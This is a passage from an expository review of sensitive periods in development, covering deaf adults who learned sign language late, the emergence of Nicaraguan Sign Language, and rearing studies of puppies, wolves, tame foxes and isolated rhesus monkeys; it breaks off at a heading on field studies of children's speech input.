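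Before this research, the evidence on missing early language came mostly from severely deprived children. Genie, an American girl, lived in near-total isolation for her first 13 years. Victor, the "Wild Boy of Aveyron", never learned French despite two years of intensive lessons from the physician Jean Itard in the early 1800s. Both had missed far more than language, so their difficulties prove little about the effects of missing language alone. Mayberry (2010), in *Early Language Acquisition and Adult Language Ability*, argues that the only people who were healthy and "lovingly cared for" as children but still acquired little or no language are found among deaf signers. Cheng, Halgren and Mayberry (2018) make the same case for studying them. When these children first encounter sign language depends largely on schools, geography and adults' beliefs, so later learners should not be less healthy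 than earlier ones.

The comparison is still imperfect. Parents who cannot talk with a child also explain, joke and reassure less, so the child misses some of the social contact that comes with language. Researchers also look for late learners who had picked up little speech, and some of these people may have other learning difficulties that kept them from doing so. Mayberry therefore tested people with normal nonverbal intelligence.

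### Adults who have signed for thirty years

The psychologist Elissa Newport compared deaf adults who had started learning American Sign Language (ASL) at different ages. According to *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*, the 30 participants were 35 to 70 years old and had at least 30 years of daily exposure to ASL. Some had learned it from birth from deaf parents, some had entered a school for deaf children between the ages of four and six, and some had first encountered it after the age of 12.

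All the signers scored close to the maximum on basic word order, but they differed in morphology, the way a language builds words from smaller meaningful parts. ASL does much of this by changing how a sign moves. For instance, a signer can change the direction of a verb to show who is doing something to whom. The late learners often used signs as fixed wholes, left out parts that the grammar requires, and were inconsistent from one test item to the next. Even those who started between four and six did worse on morphology than those who had signed from birth. By that point, more practice was unlikely to close the gap.

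Boudreault and Mayberry asked deaf adults to judge whether ASL sentences were grammatical. All had used ASL as their main language for at least ten years. One group had signed from birth, one had started at five to seven, and one at eight to thirteen. Accuracy fell as the starting age rose. The group that started latest performed close to chance on questions with words such as "who" and "what", and on relative clauses (as in "the man who left").

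Late learners of other sign languages struggle with similar parts of grammar. *Effects of Age-of-Acquisition on Proficiency in Polish Sign Language* reports that native signers noticed grammatical errors more reliably than people who had started signing in childhood or adolescence, and that the adolescent starters had particular trouble with endings that make a sign negative. *Sensitive Period Effects on the Acquisition of Language* followed two deaf children, MEI and CAL, who met ASL late. They made most of their errors on verbs whose movement has to agree with the people involved, and more errors overall than two children who had signed from birth.

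Late learners do better with the meanings of individual signs than with sentence structure. *Age of acquisition effects differ across linguistic domains in sign language* recorded brain waves and found that learning late made sentence structure more effortful to process, but not the meaning of single words. Late learning can still affect vocabulary, though. Nielson and Mayberry found that a late start affected how people produced real signs but not invented ones. This suggests that late learners can form the hand movements well enough but have trouble storing or retrieving the signs they know.

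Learning a first language late may impair even basic word order, which seemed intact in Newport's study. Some people who met their first language after early childhood misunderstand simple sentences such as "the girl pushes the boy", where either person could be the one pushing. When they describe such events, the order of their signs differs from person to person. Newport's participants may have done better because they had more practice, or because some had learned a little spoken English first.

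*First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* found that, among people who started learning British Sign Language before about age eight, those who started earlier judged its grammar better. The link held after allowing for reading age and nonverbal intelligence, which weakens the explanation that later learners have more learning difficulties. Starting age made no difference among people who started after eight, probably because most of them had already learned English and were learning sign language as a second language.

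### A late first language harms the next one too

People who learn a second language as adults usually learn it less well than those who start young, but many come close to native speakers, and there is no clear age at which learning stops. Newport's late signers could have been showing this ordinary disadvantage of older learners. To test this, Mayberry (1993) compared 27 signers who had been deaf from birth with nine who had lost their hearing in late childhood, after learning to speak. She asked them to repeat ASL sentences. The second group had learned ASL at about the same age as the latest starters among those born deaf, and had used it for as many years, but they recalled the sentences much more accurately. Learning English in early childhood had helped them learn a signed language later.

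In Mayberry's sentence-memory experiments, the later people had started learning ASL, the more often they replaced a sign with one that was similar in form but unrelated in meaning. One participant who had to repeat the sentence "I ate too much turkey and potato" signed "sleep" in place of "and". The two signs differ only in where on the body the signer makes them. Late learners seem to put more effort into the form of each sign, which leaves less for the meaning of the sentence.

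Mayberry and Elizabeth Lock then tested English by asking four groups of adults to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. Three of the groups had started learning English in school at similar ages.

| Group | Early childhood language | Result in English |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing, native speakers | English | The standard for comparison |
| Hearing, immigrants to Canada | Urdu, Spanish, German or French | Near native |
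| Deaf, with deaf parents | ASL | Near native, and almost identical to the hearing immigrants |
| Deaf, with hearing parents who did not sign | Almost none | Far worse, and near chance on relative clauses |

The deaf adults who had signed from birth did as well as the hearing immigrants, so neither deafness nor the difference between signing and speaking explains the last group's result. In another test, people matched sentences to pictures, which gave them extra clues to the meaning, but the adults with almost no early language still did badly on several structures, including passives. *Linguistic ability and early language exposure* (Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi, 2002) reports that, whether the languages were signed or spoken, deaf and hearing people who had a language in infancy learned a new one about equally well, while deaf people who had no language in infancy learned poorly.

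The language input that the developing brain relies on can be English, Urdu or ASL, heard or seen, but the child must be able to perceive it. Besides its own words and rules, an early language also seems to give the child something general that makes later languages learnable. Mayberry concludes that the critical period for language concerns the first language rather than the second. In the terms used here, "sensitive period" fits most of the evidence better, because people who start at ten still learn a great deal. For the more complex parts of grammar, however, thirty years of signing do not make up for the missing years.

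### The brain after a childhood with little language

A deaf person's brain might differ from a hearing person's because of missing sound or missing language. Comparing deaf adults who signed from birth with deaf adults who started late separates the two. In *Restricted language access during childhood affects adult brain structure*, Cheng, Roth and colleagues (2023) found that people who had little language in childhood differed in the cortex at the lower front of the brain and towards the back of the temporal lobe. These regions are part of the network that handles language in hearing people. The differences appeared in both halves of the brain, although language usually relies mainly on the left.

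*Effects of Early Language Deprivation on Brain Connectivity* examined the fibre bundles that connect the language regions in deaf native signers and in a few adults who had minimal language as children. Some earlier scans of deaf people had shown differences only in regions that process sound, while others had shown differences in language pathways too. Different proportions of late learners in the groups could explain this conflict. *Brain Morphological Modifications in Congenital and Acquired Auditory Deprivation*, a 2022 review, links late access to sign language to changes in the arcuate fasciculus, a major bundle between the language areas, and to less grey matter in the occipital lobe at the back of the head.

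Brain scans of adults cannot show when the differences arose. A childhood without language could have left the regions underdeveloped, or decades of less fluent signing could have changed them later. The samples of people with extreme deprivation are also very small. Like the behavioural tests, though, the scans are evidence that deafness alone does not cause the difference, because deaf people who signed from birth do not show it to the same degree.

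### Home sign

A deaf child whose family does not sign will still try to communicate. The system of gestures that such a child invents is called home sign, and it usually starts from the gestures that hearing people around the child make when they talk. Home signers point a great deal. *Creating a communication system from scratch* notes that young home signers prefer to refer to an object by pointing rather than by imitating its appearance, and use imitative gestures for actions.

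Home sign has some of the properties of a language. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues found that home signers order their gestures in regular ways that do not appear in their mothers' gestures. Adult home signers also change the shape of the hand to distinguish an action that somebody performs from an event that just happens, as users of established sign languages do (*From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* follows one child's handshapes over time). A more basic property of spoken language is that words are built from a small set of clearly distinct sounds that mean nothing by themselves. *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology* (Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow, 2025) compares pointing-finger and flat-hand shapes in deaf children's home signs with the same shapes in their mothers' gestures. It concludes that the children had separated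 the handshapes into distinct forms, a first step towards a system like this, without learning to do so from an adult.

Home sign lacks other features of language. Every home signer's system is different, and one person's usage varies from one occasion to the next. In an early account of signing in Nicaragua, Kegl, Senghas and Coppola write that home sign there lacked most characteristics of a full language, particularly in syntax. Home signers often express how something moves or where it goes, but seldom express both in sequence. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reviews a Turkish study in which home signers combined the two in one movement for about half of such events and showed only the direction for roughly another 35 per cent.

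Home signers have social lives and send plenty of messages, but they receive very little language in return, which may be one reason home sign stays limited. Relatives may understand only part of it and rarely use it in the same way. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that hearing people use these gestures with the home signer but never with each other. It also found that adult home signers had difficulty understanding that other people can hold false beliefs.

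Home sign doesn't seem to protect children from the effects of a late first language. Kegl and colleagues report that older deaf Nicaraguans who first met other deaf people well after childhood mostly failed to acquire the shared sign language. Younger signers call them *no-sabes*, "know-nothings". Nobody knows whether children with richer home sign systems later learn a full language better.

### How deaf children came together in Managua

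Nicaragua had no deaf community before the 1970s. Most deaf people stayed at home, those who attended the few small schools rarely saw classmates outside them, and deafness seldom passed from parent to child. Then a special school in Managua expanded and became more accessible to the public in 1979, and a vocational school for adolescents opened at the start of the 1980s. Accounts disagree about the special school's founding year and about enrolment. Senghas and Coppola (2001), in *Children Creating Language*, say the school opened in 1977 and that the two schools had more than 400 deaf students by 1983. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, a 2024 study, gives 1974 and an enrolment of 251. By either count, hundreds of deaf children and teenagers met each other for the first time within a few years.

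None of the schoolchildren knew a deaf adult who signed. Their teachers had little success teaching them to speak and lipread Spanish, but let them gesture on the buses and in the school grounds. The children's home signs began to converge into a shared system. New students of all ages joined every year and learned from those already there. By the mid-1980s deaf adolescents were meeting regularly at weekends. By 2004 about 800 people, aged 4 to 45, used what linguists call Nicaraguan Sign Language.

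Linguists did not record the earliest signing, so they reconstruct it from signers alive today. If people largely keep the grammar they acquired as children, someone who joined the community in 1980 still signs something like the language of the early 1980s. Researchers therefore group signers into cohorts by the year they joined and compare how they sign now. In most languages, a younger group that differs from its elders may just not have finished learning, but here the younger group's signing could be more developed, so researchers need a way to tell which is true.

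### Using space to keep track of people

Ann Senghas and Marie Coppola studied a grammatical device that the children could not have copied from Spanish. In many sign languages, it can matter whether a sign is made in front of the chest or off to one side. Signing "see" and "pay" towards the same spot on the left can show that one man was both seen and paid. If location has no such meaning, the same signs might describe one man who was seen and another who was paid.

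Researchers showed a two-minute cartoon to 24 deaf Nicaraguans and filmed each one telling the story to a deaf friend. The first cohort was the thirteen who had joined the community by 1983, and the second was the eleven who joined later. Each cohort included people who had joined before about age six and a half, between that age and ten, and after ten. The figures below are averages for each whole cohort.

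| | Joined by 1983 | Joined after 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of exposure to the language | 14 | 8 |
| Shifts in location per verb that linked signs to the same person or thing | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Shifts in location per verb for other purposes | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Smallest meaningful units signed per minute | 194 | 234 |

The second cohort had fewer years of practice but signed faster and used location more often to link signs, so incomplete learning cannot explain the difference. Other uses of location were about as common in both cohorts, so the second cohort's signers were not simply moving their hands around more. They had given a more specific meaning to a use of location that was looser in the first cohort. In related work on comprehension, Senghas found that only the second cohort took the location of a sign as a clue to who was involved.

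Only people who had joined young showed the gain. Among signers who had joined after the age of ten, the two cohorts used location about equally. These late joiners also signed much more slowly than the rest, at 135 units per minute compared with 262 for the youngest joiners. If adults had been developing the grammar, the more experienced first cohort would have been ahead.

This is the weakest part of the evidence statistically. With 24 people in six groups, each comparison between cohorts at a given starting age rests on eight signers, and the differences in linking were significant only on one-tailed tests, which look only for a difference in the predicted direction. This makes later studies of other features important. Senghas (2003), in *Intergenerational influence and ontogenetic development in the emergence of spatial grammar*, found that changes appeared first among preadolescent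 signers and then spread to younger children, but not to adults. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* traced a related change, as signers moved from naming each character when they changed point of view to marking the change by position in space. Kocab, Senghas and Snedeker (2016) found that all three cohorts they tested could describe events that happened one after another, but only people from the second and third could describe more complicated relations in time.

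### A cat rolls down a hill

Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children creating core properties of language*, studied how signers break an event into parts. When a cartoon cat tumbles down a steep street, it rolls and descends at the same time. Linguists call the rolling the movement's manner and the descent its path. A person gesturing can show both at once by circling a hand while lowering it. Most languages use separate elements for manner and path, as English does in "rolling down".

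The researchers compared the signing of ten people from each of three cohorts, all of whom had begun signing by age six, with the hand gestures ten hearing Nicaraguans made while telling the same story in Spanish. The table shows how often the descriptions that included both manner and path used each method. Some descriptions used both methods, so a row can add up to more than 100.

| | Both in one movement | Separate movements in sequence |
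|---|---|---|
| Hearing people's gestures | 100% | 0% |
| Signers who joined before 1984 | 73% | 27% |
| Signers who joined from 1984 to 1993 | 32% | 78% |
| Signers who joined after 1993 | 38% | 73% |

To describe the cat, a signer from one of the later cohorts might sign "cat", then "roll", then "descend". The single gesture made it obvious that the cat rolled as it descended, but "roll descend" could also mean that the cat rolled and then went down. Some signers removed the ambiguity by repeating the first sign, producing "cat roll descend roll". The two "rolls" act like a pair of brackets, showing that the descent happened during the rolling. The whole group can then go inside another pair, as in "waddle roll descend roll waddle". With a few separate signs and a rule for nesting them, a signer can describe events that nobody has signed before.

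The bracket construction is less clearly the work of later children than the splitting of manner and path into separate signs. Signers in all three cohorts used it, but only ten of the 30, two of them from the earliest cohort, used it to join manner and path. The earliest cohort evidently had some of the tools already. The later cohorts made separate signs the usual way of describing movement, and the third cohort used them no more than the second.

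### What a community of children can supply

A deaf child alone with hearing relatives invents home sign, which remains a limited system. The founders in Managua were children in the same position who built a shared language when they met, but their language stayed simpler than the later version. The next wave of children learned this partly organised language and made it more regular. Senghas and Coppola suggest that one child's sensitive period is too short to create a language from nothing, but that successive cohorts can in effect join their sensitive periods together, each starting where the last one stopped.

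So a child needs other people who use a language with them, but the language need not be mature. Children can also improve on poor input. One deaf boy in the United States learned ASL only from deaf parents who had not mastered it, yet he consistently followed rules that they applied inconsistently. The children in Managua who joined after 1983 did something similar on a larger scale. In Greenough and colleagues' terms, the expected input seems to be a shared system in regular use among people who respond, and the children's own learning abilities supply much of its structure. This is less than most parents provide but much more than a home signer gets.

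### How much came from gesture, Spanish or teachers

The raw material came from hearing people. Senghas and colleagues say that the signs for movement closely resemble the gestures that accompany Spanish. In *From Seed to System*, Kocab, Senghas and Pyers (2022) studied the origins of the facial expressions and body movements that accompany questions such as "who?" and "where?". They identified six of these in 34 signers from three cohorts and compared them with the expressions of 16 Spanish speakers who did not sign. They propose that some of a new language's markers come from gestures already used in the surroundings, and that later learners make their use systematic.

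Whether the grammar came from the same source is more contentious. The hearing Nicaraguans never separated manner from path in their gestures, but they were talking at the time, and their words may have expressed the two separately. Hearing people who have to gesture without speaking are a fairer comparison, and *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports that they, too, typically combine manner and path in one gesture. Gesture therefore supplied the movements but not the habit of separating manner from path.

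Spanish is a more plausible influence on this feature than on the use of space, because Spanish, like English, puts manner and path into separate words. But the children learned very little Spanish, and if lessons had supplied the structure, the founders should have it too, since they had the same kind of lessons as later children. For the same reason, the structure is unlikely to have come from the teachers, who also did not sign and were trying to teach something else. The schools' essential contribution was probably to bring many deaf children together and let them communicate.

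A harder problem is that the cohorts differ in more than one respect. *Constructing Complexity in a Young Sign Language* points out that members of the first cohort were older when they arrived and had no one to learn from. Senghas and her colleagues controlled for age by comparing people who had started at similar ages, and the later cohorts still did better. That leaves the difference in input, which their explanation relies on. It is less certain that children have a special ability to create grammar. *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages* allows that younger children may just have more years in which to apply whatever ability they have.

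### A village where hearing people sign too

Al-Sayyid is a Bedouin village in southern Israel with about 4,000 people, of whom about 150 are deaf. Its sign language began some 90 years ago with four deaf siblings and their family. Many hearing villagers use it, so a deaf child there has adults to learn from, unlike the founders in Managua. Even so, grammatical structure appeared much more gradually than the team studying the village had expected. Sandler (2018), in *The Body as Evidence for the Nature of Language*, recalls that the team had assumed children in such a favourable setting would quickly develop the complex grammar of established sign languages. The village's signers did not develop the use of space to mark who does what to whom, whereas children in Managua were developing spatial grammar within about two decades.

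If children build grammar wherever adults provide even partial input, signing in Al-Sayyid should have developed grammar faster. One possible explanation is that a village gains only a few deaf infants at a time, while in Managua dozens of deaf children arrived at once and learned mostly from each other. Another is that neighbours who know the same people and places can leave a lot unsaid, whereas children from different families all over a city cannot. *Community interactions and phonemic inventories* offers both explanations for a village sign language in the Taurus mountains of Turkey, which also changed more slowly than Nicaraguan signing. According to *Thematic roles*, its first generation seems to have had no consistent way of showing who did what to whom, but the second and third had one, whereas even the earliest Nicaraguan cohort used word order to distinguish a person who acts from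 an object acted on.

Villages and schools differ in so many ways that two or three cases cannot show which difference matters. More cases may help, and *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil*, from December 2025, describes another new sign language and notes that researchers have reported many more village sign languages in recent years. For a deaf child in Al-Sayyid, though, the slow growth of the grammar matters less than having people around who sign, because even a young or simple language shared by many people is available from birth, unlike an elaborate one that the child first meets at the age of 12.

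## Rearing experiments with puppies, wolves and monkeys

Experimenters can decide which puppies meet people, at what age and for how long, while keeping the rest of their surroundings the same. They can also raise two closely related species in the same way to see how much inherited dispositions matter under that upbringing. Studies of deaf children of hearing parents lack this control, because researchers did not choose when the children first encountered a language.

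### Puppies in a fenced field

In 1945 a laboratory in Bar Harbor, Maine, began a long research programme on heredity and social behaviour in dogs. John Paul Scott, who led the work, recalls in *Critical Periods in the Development of Social Behavior in Puppies* that his group followed puppies closely to find the ages at which heredity was most likely to affect them. They noticed that the puppies' surroundings also had an unusually strong effect at certain ages, and proposed that puppies have critical periods.

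Freedman, King and Elliot tested the idea in *Critical period in the social development of dogs* (1961). They kept litters with their mothers in fenced one-acre fields from 2 to 14 weeks of age. At different ages they brought puppies indoors, played with them for a week and put them back. Control puppies had no contact with people until they were 14 weeks old. After five weeks of age, the puppies increasingly tended to back away from people. By 14 weeks, the control puppies withdrew so strongly that the experimenters could no longer form a normal relationship with them. Freedman and his colleagues estimated that the critical period begins at about two and a half weeks of age and ends between nine and thirteen weeks.

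The experiment gives better evidence of when this period ends than of when it starts. A puppy that had its week of play at three weeks of age then spent about ten weeks without people, while one that had it at nine weeks spent only four. If early play had little effect, the puppy may have forgotten it.

Scott and Fuller (1965), in *Genetics and the Social Behaviour of the Dog*, gave a wider account based on the whole Bar Harbor programme. They put the socialisation period at 3 to 14 weeks and held that regular human contact in those weeks is particularly important for preventing fear of people in adulthood. They thought the period begins when a puppy's senses and legs work well enough for it to approach others, and ends as it grows afraid of anything unfamiliar. Many later authors end the period at 12 weeks.

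Puppies need little contact with people to become socialised to them. The review *Canine Socialisation* describes a 1967 study in which two 20-minute sessions a week, from 3 to 12 weeks of age, were enough. A later programme for laboratory beagles succeeded with less than five minutes a week. Both judged success by how the dog reacted to an experimenter in a laboratory, which is a poor guide to how it would cope in a busy street. In *Comparative Social Cognition*, Kubinyi, Virányi and Miklósi (2007) add that electric shocks did not reduce puppies' tendency to approach people. This suggests that puppies don't come to like people only because people bring them good things.

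It is less clear that puppies are prepared for people in particular. Puppies that grow up with rabbits or cats also come to prefer them, and Kubinyi and colleagues leave open whether dogs evolved a special attraction to humans or just became less selective about their companions. The expected input may be any companion who is regularly around at the right age.

The effects of missing the company of other dogs seem easier to reverse. Puppies raised apart from other dogs, or with cats, at first behave abnormally towards dogs, but one or two weeks with their own kind restores normal behaviour. Wolves recover in a similar way. In *Species-Specific Differences and Similarities in the Behavior of Hand-Raised Dog and Wolf*, Gácsi, Topál and colleagues (2005) interpret this as a sign that the animals have a strong inborn preference for their own species. So a puppy's sensitive period for socialisation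 ends at different times for different kinds of partner.

These experiments concern deprivation, but harm seems to matter over a longer stretch of a dog's youth. The 2025 study *Influence of early life adversity and breed on aggression and fear* found that dogs with adverse experiences in their first six months were on average more fearful and aggressive than dogs whose adverse experiences came later.

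### Why wolf cubs need people sooner

For a wolf to accept people, it has to be taken from its mother as a cub before its eyes open, at around ten days, and kept in human company almost constantly. Kubinyi and colleagues report that in a 1980s study, cubs that spent 12 hours a day with people and 12 with a wolf mother, from the 11th day to the sixth week, were nearly as wary of humans as cubs that had no human contact. For a puppy, 40 minutes of human contact a week can be enough.

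The biologist Kathryn Lord found a possible reason when she recorded how 7 wolf cubs and 43 dog puppies responded to familiar and new smells, sounds and sights between the ages of two and seven weeks. ENN, an environmental news site, reported that both species could smell at two weeks, hear at four and see by six. But wolf cubs started walking about and exploring at two weeks, when they were still deaf and blind, while puppies started at about four weeks.

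In Lord's view, both species have a socialisation window of about four weeks, so the wolf's is well under way before the cub can hear or see much. A cub gets to know its companions mainly by smell, and later finds each new sound and sight frightening. A puppy starts exploring with more of its senses working, so it can learn what people smell and sound like together. This would explain why hand-rearing a wolf has to start so early, and why hand-reared wolves accept their carers but stay nervous of strangers. The evidence is thin, though. It comes from only seven cubs, and other researchers have reported that cubs become fearful at ages from four to eight weeks.

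Lord's finding also complicates experiments in which dogs and wolves are raised the same way. A carer who treats a three-week-old cub and puppy identically gives them different experiences, because the cub is already exploring and the puppy is not.

### Thirteen wolves and eleven dogs in Budapest

Between 2001 and 2003, researchers in Budapest raised 13 wolf cubs and 11 mongrel puppies, starting when the animals were four to six days old. Each animal had its own carer, who spent 24 hours a day with it for the first two to four months. The carers carried the animals in pouches, slept beside them, and took them on buses and to university classes. The cubs and puppies also met others of their own species at least once a week.

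Differences between the puppies and the cubs appeared within weeks. Gácsi and colleagues tested the animals at three, four and five weeks, and a familiar experimenter picked them up before and after each test. The puppies never growled or tried to bite in their 99 encounters. Nine of the 13 cubs did so, in 29 of their 112 encounters. At five weeks, puppies looked at people's faces more often than cubs did. Cubs preferred their own carer to a less familiar human, but showed no preference between their carer and an adult dog.

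In another test, the experimenters rewarded nine-week-old puppies and wolf cubs with food each time they made eye contact. At first both tried to get at the plate of food directly. By the fourth minute the puppies looked at the experimenter much more than the cubs did, and the cubs still mostly watched the plate. Only three puppies and four cubs took part, so this result is preliminary, but it fits the researchers' later finding that when a piece of meat was impossible to reach, dogs soon turned to look at their carer, while wolves kept trying by themselves or gave up.

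The wolves did become manageable. Kubinyi and colleagues tested eight of them at the age of one or two. All eight came to their carer when she called their names, in 22 seconds on average, and let her put dog socks on their paws. They also sat down for a woman they had never met, but four showed signs of aggression when she tried to put a collar on them. The results cannot show how safe a hand-reared adult wolf is, because the project stopped testing the wolves before they were fully adult and the carers had tried throughout to avoid conflict with them.

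### Can a wolf become attached to a person?

The Strange Situation Test was designed for one-year-old children and their mothers. In the version for dogs, the animal spends a few minutes at a time in a room with its carer, with a stranger, with both or alone. If it is attached to the carer, it should greet and follow the carer more than the stranger, seek contact after a separation, and explore more freely when the carer is there.

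In *Attachment to humans*, Topál, Gácsi and colleagues (2005) gave the test to the Budapest animals at 16 weeks, and to ordinary pet puppies. Both groups of puppies responded more to their owner than to the stranger, but the wolves did not. The hand-reared puppies behaved much like the pets, despite having spent far more time with people. Topál and colleagues concluded that domestication had changed the genetic basis of attachment in dogs.

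*Human‐directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation for human–dog attachment* (2022) reached a different conclusion, that the ability to become attached to a person already existed in wolves before domestication. Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues, a Swedish team, raised 10 wolves and 12 Alaskan huskies, a type of sled dog, from the age of ten days. Four or five carers looked after each year's animals, with someone present 24 hours a day for the first two months. At 23 weeks, both species greeted the familiar carer more than the stranger, touched her more and explored more when she was present. The wolves paced a great deal, which is a sign of stress, but paced less when she came back into the room. Unlike the dogs, they also crouched when the stranger was there.

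Gácsi, Miklósi and Topál (2023), three members of the Budapest group, objected in *Comment on “Human‐directed attachment behaviour in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation”* that the test needs an unfamiliar room, because mild stress makes an infant seek its carer, and the Swedish animals knew the room. The familiar woman was also one of several carers, so she might not have been an attachment figure for any of the animals. All the dogs came from two litters of huskies. They added that attachment requires more than telling a familiar person from a stranger, which a wolf that fears strangers will do even if it isn't attached to anyone. The wolves also tried to follow the stranger out of the room, even when their carer stayed behind.

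Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues (2023) replied in *Commentary by Gácsi et al. (2023) highlights general misconceptions* that the wolves' pacing proved they were stressed, whatever room they were in. They pointed out that the Budapest wolves had moved to an animal park up to two months before their test, while the dogs still lived with their carers. The Budapest group's own accounts are consistent with this. Kubinyi and colleagues say constant care lasted 9 to 16 weeks, depending on the animal, so some wolves may have seen their carers only once or twice a week for some time before the test at 16 weeks.

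Gácsi and colleagues also suggested that the Swedish wolves' fear of strangers was a sign of poor socialisation, since similar studies had not reported such fear. That is hard to reconcile with the Budapest group's earlier work, in which four of the eight older wolves held their tails between their legs when an unfamiliar woman invited them to play.

Both teams' wolves therefore knew their carers and were uneasy with strangers, and other work suggests that the bond lasts. Lenkei, Újváry and colleagues (2020), in *Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler*, found that adult hand-reared wolves showed more stress and contact seeking when separated from their handler. Whether this counts as attachment depends partly on how the term is defined. A better experiment would give every wolf its own carer, keep the pair together until the test, and hold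 the test in an unfamiliar room. Such an experiment may never take place, because Hansen Wheat and colleagues consider it unethical to raise wolves singly without constant access to other wolves.

### Following a pointing hand

A related dispute concerns whether dogs are born ready to understand human gestures. In a 2021 study, Hannah Salomons and colleagues tested 44 dog and 37 wolf puppies. An experimenter hid food in one of two bowls, then either pointed to the right one or placed a marker beside it. The wolves had received 12 or 24 hours of human care a day since they were ten or eleven days old. The dogs had stayed with their mothers and littermates until about eight weeks, meeting people mainly during short routine care, and then went to live with families. The dogs still did better, and Salomons and colleagues concluded that domestication had given them an early-emerging skill for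 communicating with people.

Hansen Wheat, van der Bijl and Wynne (2022), in *Rearing condition and willingness to approach a stranger explain differences*, reanalysed the data on pointing. Of the 31 dogs in that test, 18 had already moved in with families. The wolves did significantly worse than these older dogs but not significantly worse than the younger ones. The dogs were about 30 times as willing as the wolves to approach a strange person, and a statistical model that used only this willingness fitted the results as well as one that used only species. Twelve other wolves had been too nervous to test.

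In reply, *Response to Hansen Wheat et al* (Salomons, Smith and colleagues, 2023) compared the youngest dogs, which had not yet left their litters, with wolves. The table shows how often each group chose the right bowl. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Group | Number | Pointing | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs up to 9 weeks, still with their litters | 13 | 70.5% | 85.9% |
| Wolves up to 9 weeks | 5 | 60.0% | 56.7% |
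| Wolves of about 12 weeks | 13 | 57.7% | 56.4% |

The evidence on pointing is weak, because the young dogs' advantage over the 12-week-old wolves just reached significance on a one-tailed test. The difference on the marker is much larger, and the reanalysis did not address it. Salomons and colleagues also argue that nervousness cannot explain the results, because an animal had to approach a bowl whether or not it chose correctly, and the wolves did as well as the dogs on a memory test that required the same approach. But a nervous animal could reach a bowl and still pay less attention to the person beside it. Salomons and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of species from the effect of willingness to approach strangers with their data.

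The Budapest wolves suggest how the two might be connected. At four months they could follow a finger held close to the bowl, but did poorly when the experimenter pointed briefly from further away. Kubinyi and colleagues think this was partly because they seldom looked at the person. After extensive training they looked more, and by 11 months they did as well as untrained dogs of the same age. The wolves could evidently learn what pointing means. A puppy that often looks at people's faces gets many more chances to learn human gestures than a cub in the same home, so a small difference in attention could grow into a large difference in knowledge. Crawling infants likewise produce some of the input their development relies on.

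### Foxes bred for tameness

Wolves and dogs differ in many ways, and comparing them cannot show which differences matter. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia that bred silver foxes from fur farms for tameness alone. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Staff tested how each young fox reacted to being offered food and touched, and bred only from the tamest, typically about a fifth of the females and a twentieth of the males. The foxes had only brief contact with people, so that any change would come from breeding rather than handling. After forty years of breeding, most of the foxes were eager for human company.

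Their socialisation window had also grown longer. Unselected fox pups became fearful at about six weeks, and the selected pups at nine weeks or later. The selected pups also responded to sounds and opened their eyes slightly earlier. Selection for tameness thus gave them more time to get used to people before they became fearful. When researchers moved pups between tame and aggressive mothers, the pups still behaved like their genetic parents, so maternal care alone did not explain the change.

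Popular accounts often say the fox experiment turned a wild animal into something like a dog within a few decades. In 2020 Lord, who had compared wolf cubs and puppies, and several colleagues challenged this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They showed that the founding foxes came from stock that breeders in eastern Canada had kept for fur since the late nineteenth century. Those breeders had already selected for tameness, and some traits credited to Belyaev's selection, such as white patches in the coat, predated it. Trut and other members of the project disputed the criticism.

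The criticism matters most for claims about coats and ears, and about how quickly a wild animal can be domesticated. It matters less for the finding about timing, which comes from comparing selected foxes with unselected farm foxes. But there was only one tame population, so some of the changes in timing could have spread by chance along with tameness.

### Monkeys raised alone

A dog that met no people until it was 14 weeks old and a wolf that people raised from its tenth day may both shrink from strangers as adults. The dog is disposed to accept people but missed the early contact it needed. The wolf had that contact but has different dispositions, which is why the hand-reared wolf serves as an analogy in arguments about AI with humanlike drives. An observer could not tell from their fear alone which explanation applied to which animal. Showing the effect of missing early contact requires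 comparing animals of the same species raised with and without it, and the starkest comparisons come from monkeys.

In the 1960s the psychologist Harry Harlow and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin kept infant rhesus monkeys alone in closed chambers from shortly after birth. Monkeys released after three months soon learned to play with others, but those released after six months huddled, rocked, clutched themselves and hardly played. A year of isolation did still more damage. Total isolation removes so many kinds of input at once that these experiments cannot show which missing one caused the damage. Seeing faces was probably not the crucial one, because the face-deprived monkeys later joined social groups normally.

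For some years the damage looked permanent. When isolated monkeys were put with normal monkeys of the same age, the normal ones attacked them and the isolates withdrew further. In *Social Rehabilitation of Isolate-Reared Monkeys* (1972), Stephen Suomi and Harlow reported trying younger partners. They paired four males that had spent six months in isolation with normal three-month-old females, which at that age still cling to others and play only in simple ways. The females approached the isolates and clung to them instead of attacking. The isolates eventually clung back, then began to play, and after about six months of regular sessions most of their abnormal behaviour had disappeared. Melinda Novak and Harlow later reported similar progress in monkeys isolated for their whole first year.

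Suomi and Harlow thought that the young females helped the isolates recover because they offered contact first and play later, roughly the order in which an infant monkey normally experiences them. The isolates could benefit from this simpler company, although they could not benefit from that of monkeys their own age. The study included only four isolates, and their recovery while young does not guarantee that they behaved normally as adults.

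If the experimenters had stopped after the failure with same-age partners, they would have concluded that the first six months were a critical period. The results with younger partners point to a sensitive period instead. Evidence for a critical period is only as strong as the attempts to supply the input late. The same caution applies to the 14-week limit in puppies, because Freedman and his colleagues showed that ordinary human handling came too late for the control puppies but did not show that a gentler or more gradual introduction would also have failed.

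## Field studies of what children in different societies receive

Researchers cannot isolate children as Harlow's group isolated infant monkeys, but they can compare societies that raise children in very different ways. If many children in one society go without a particular experience and still grow into healthy, competent adults, normal development does not depend on it, though it may be useful in other societies. But an experience that nearly every child has, such as seeing the moon, is not necessarily essential. To show that a universal experience matters, researchers need evidence from children who missed it.

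### Minutes of speech per hour

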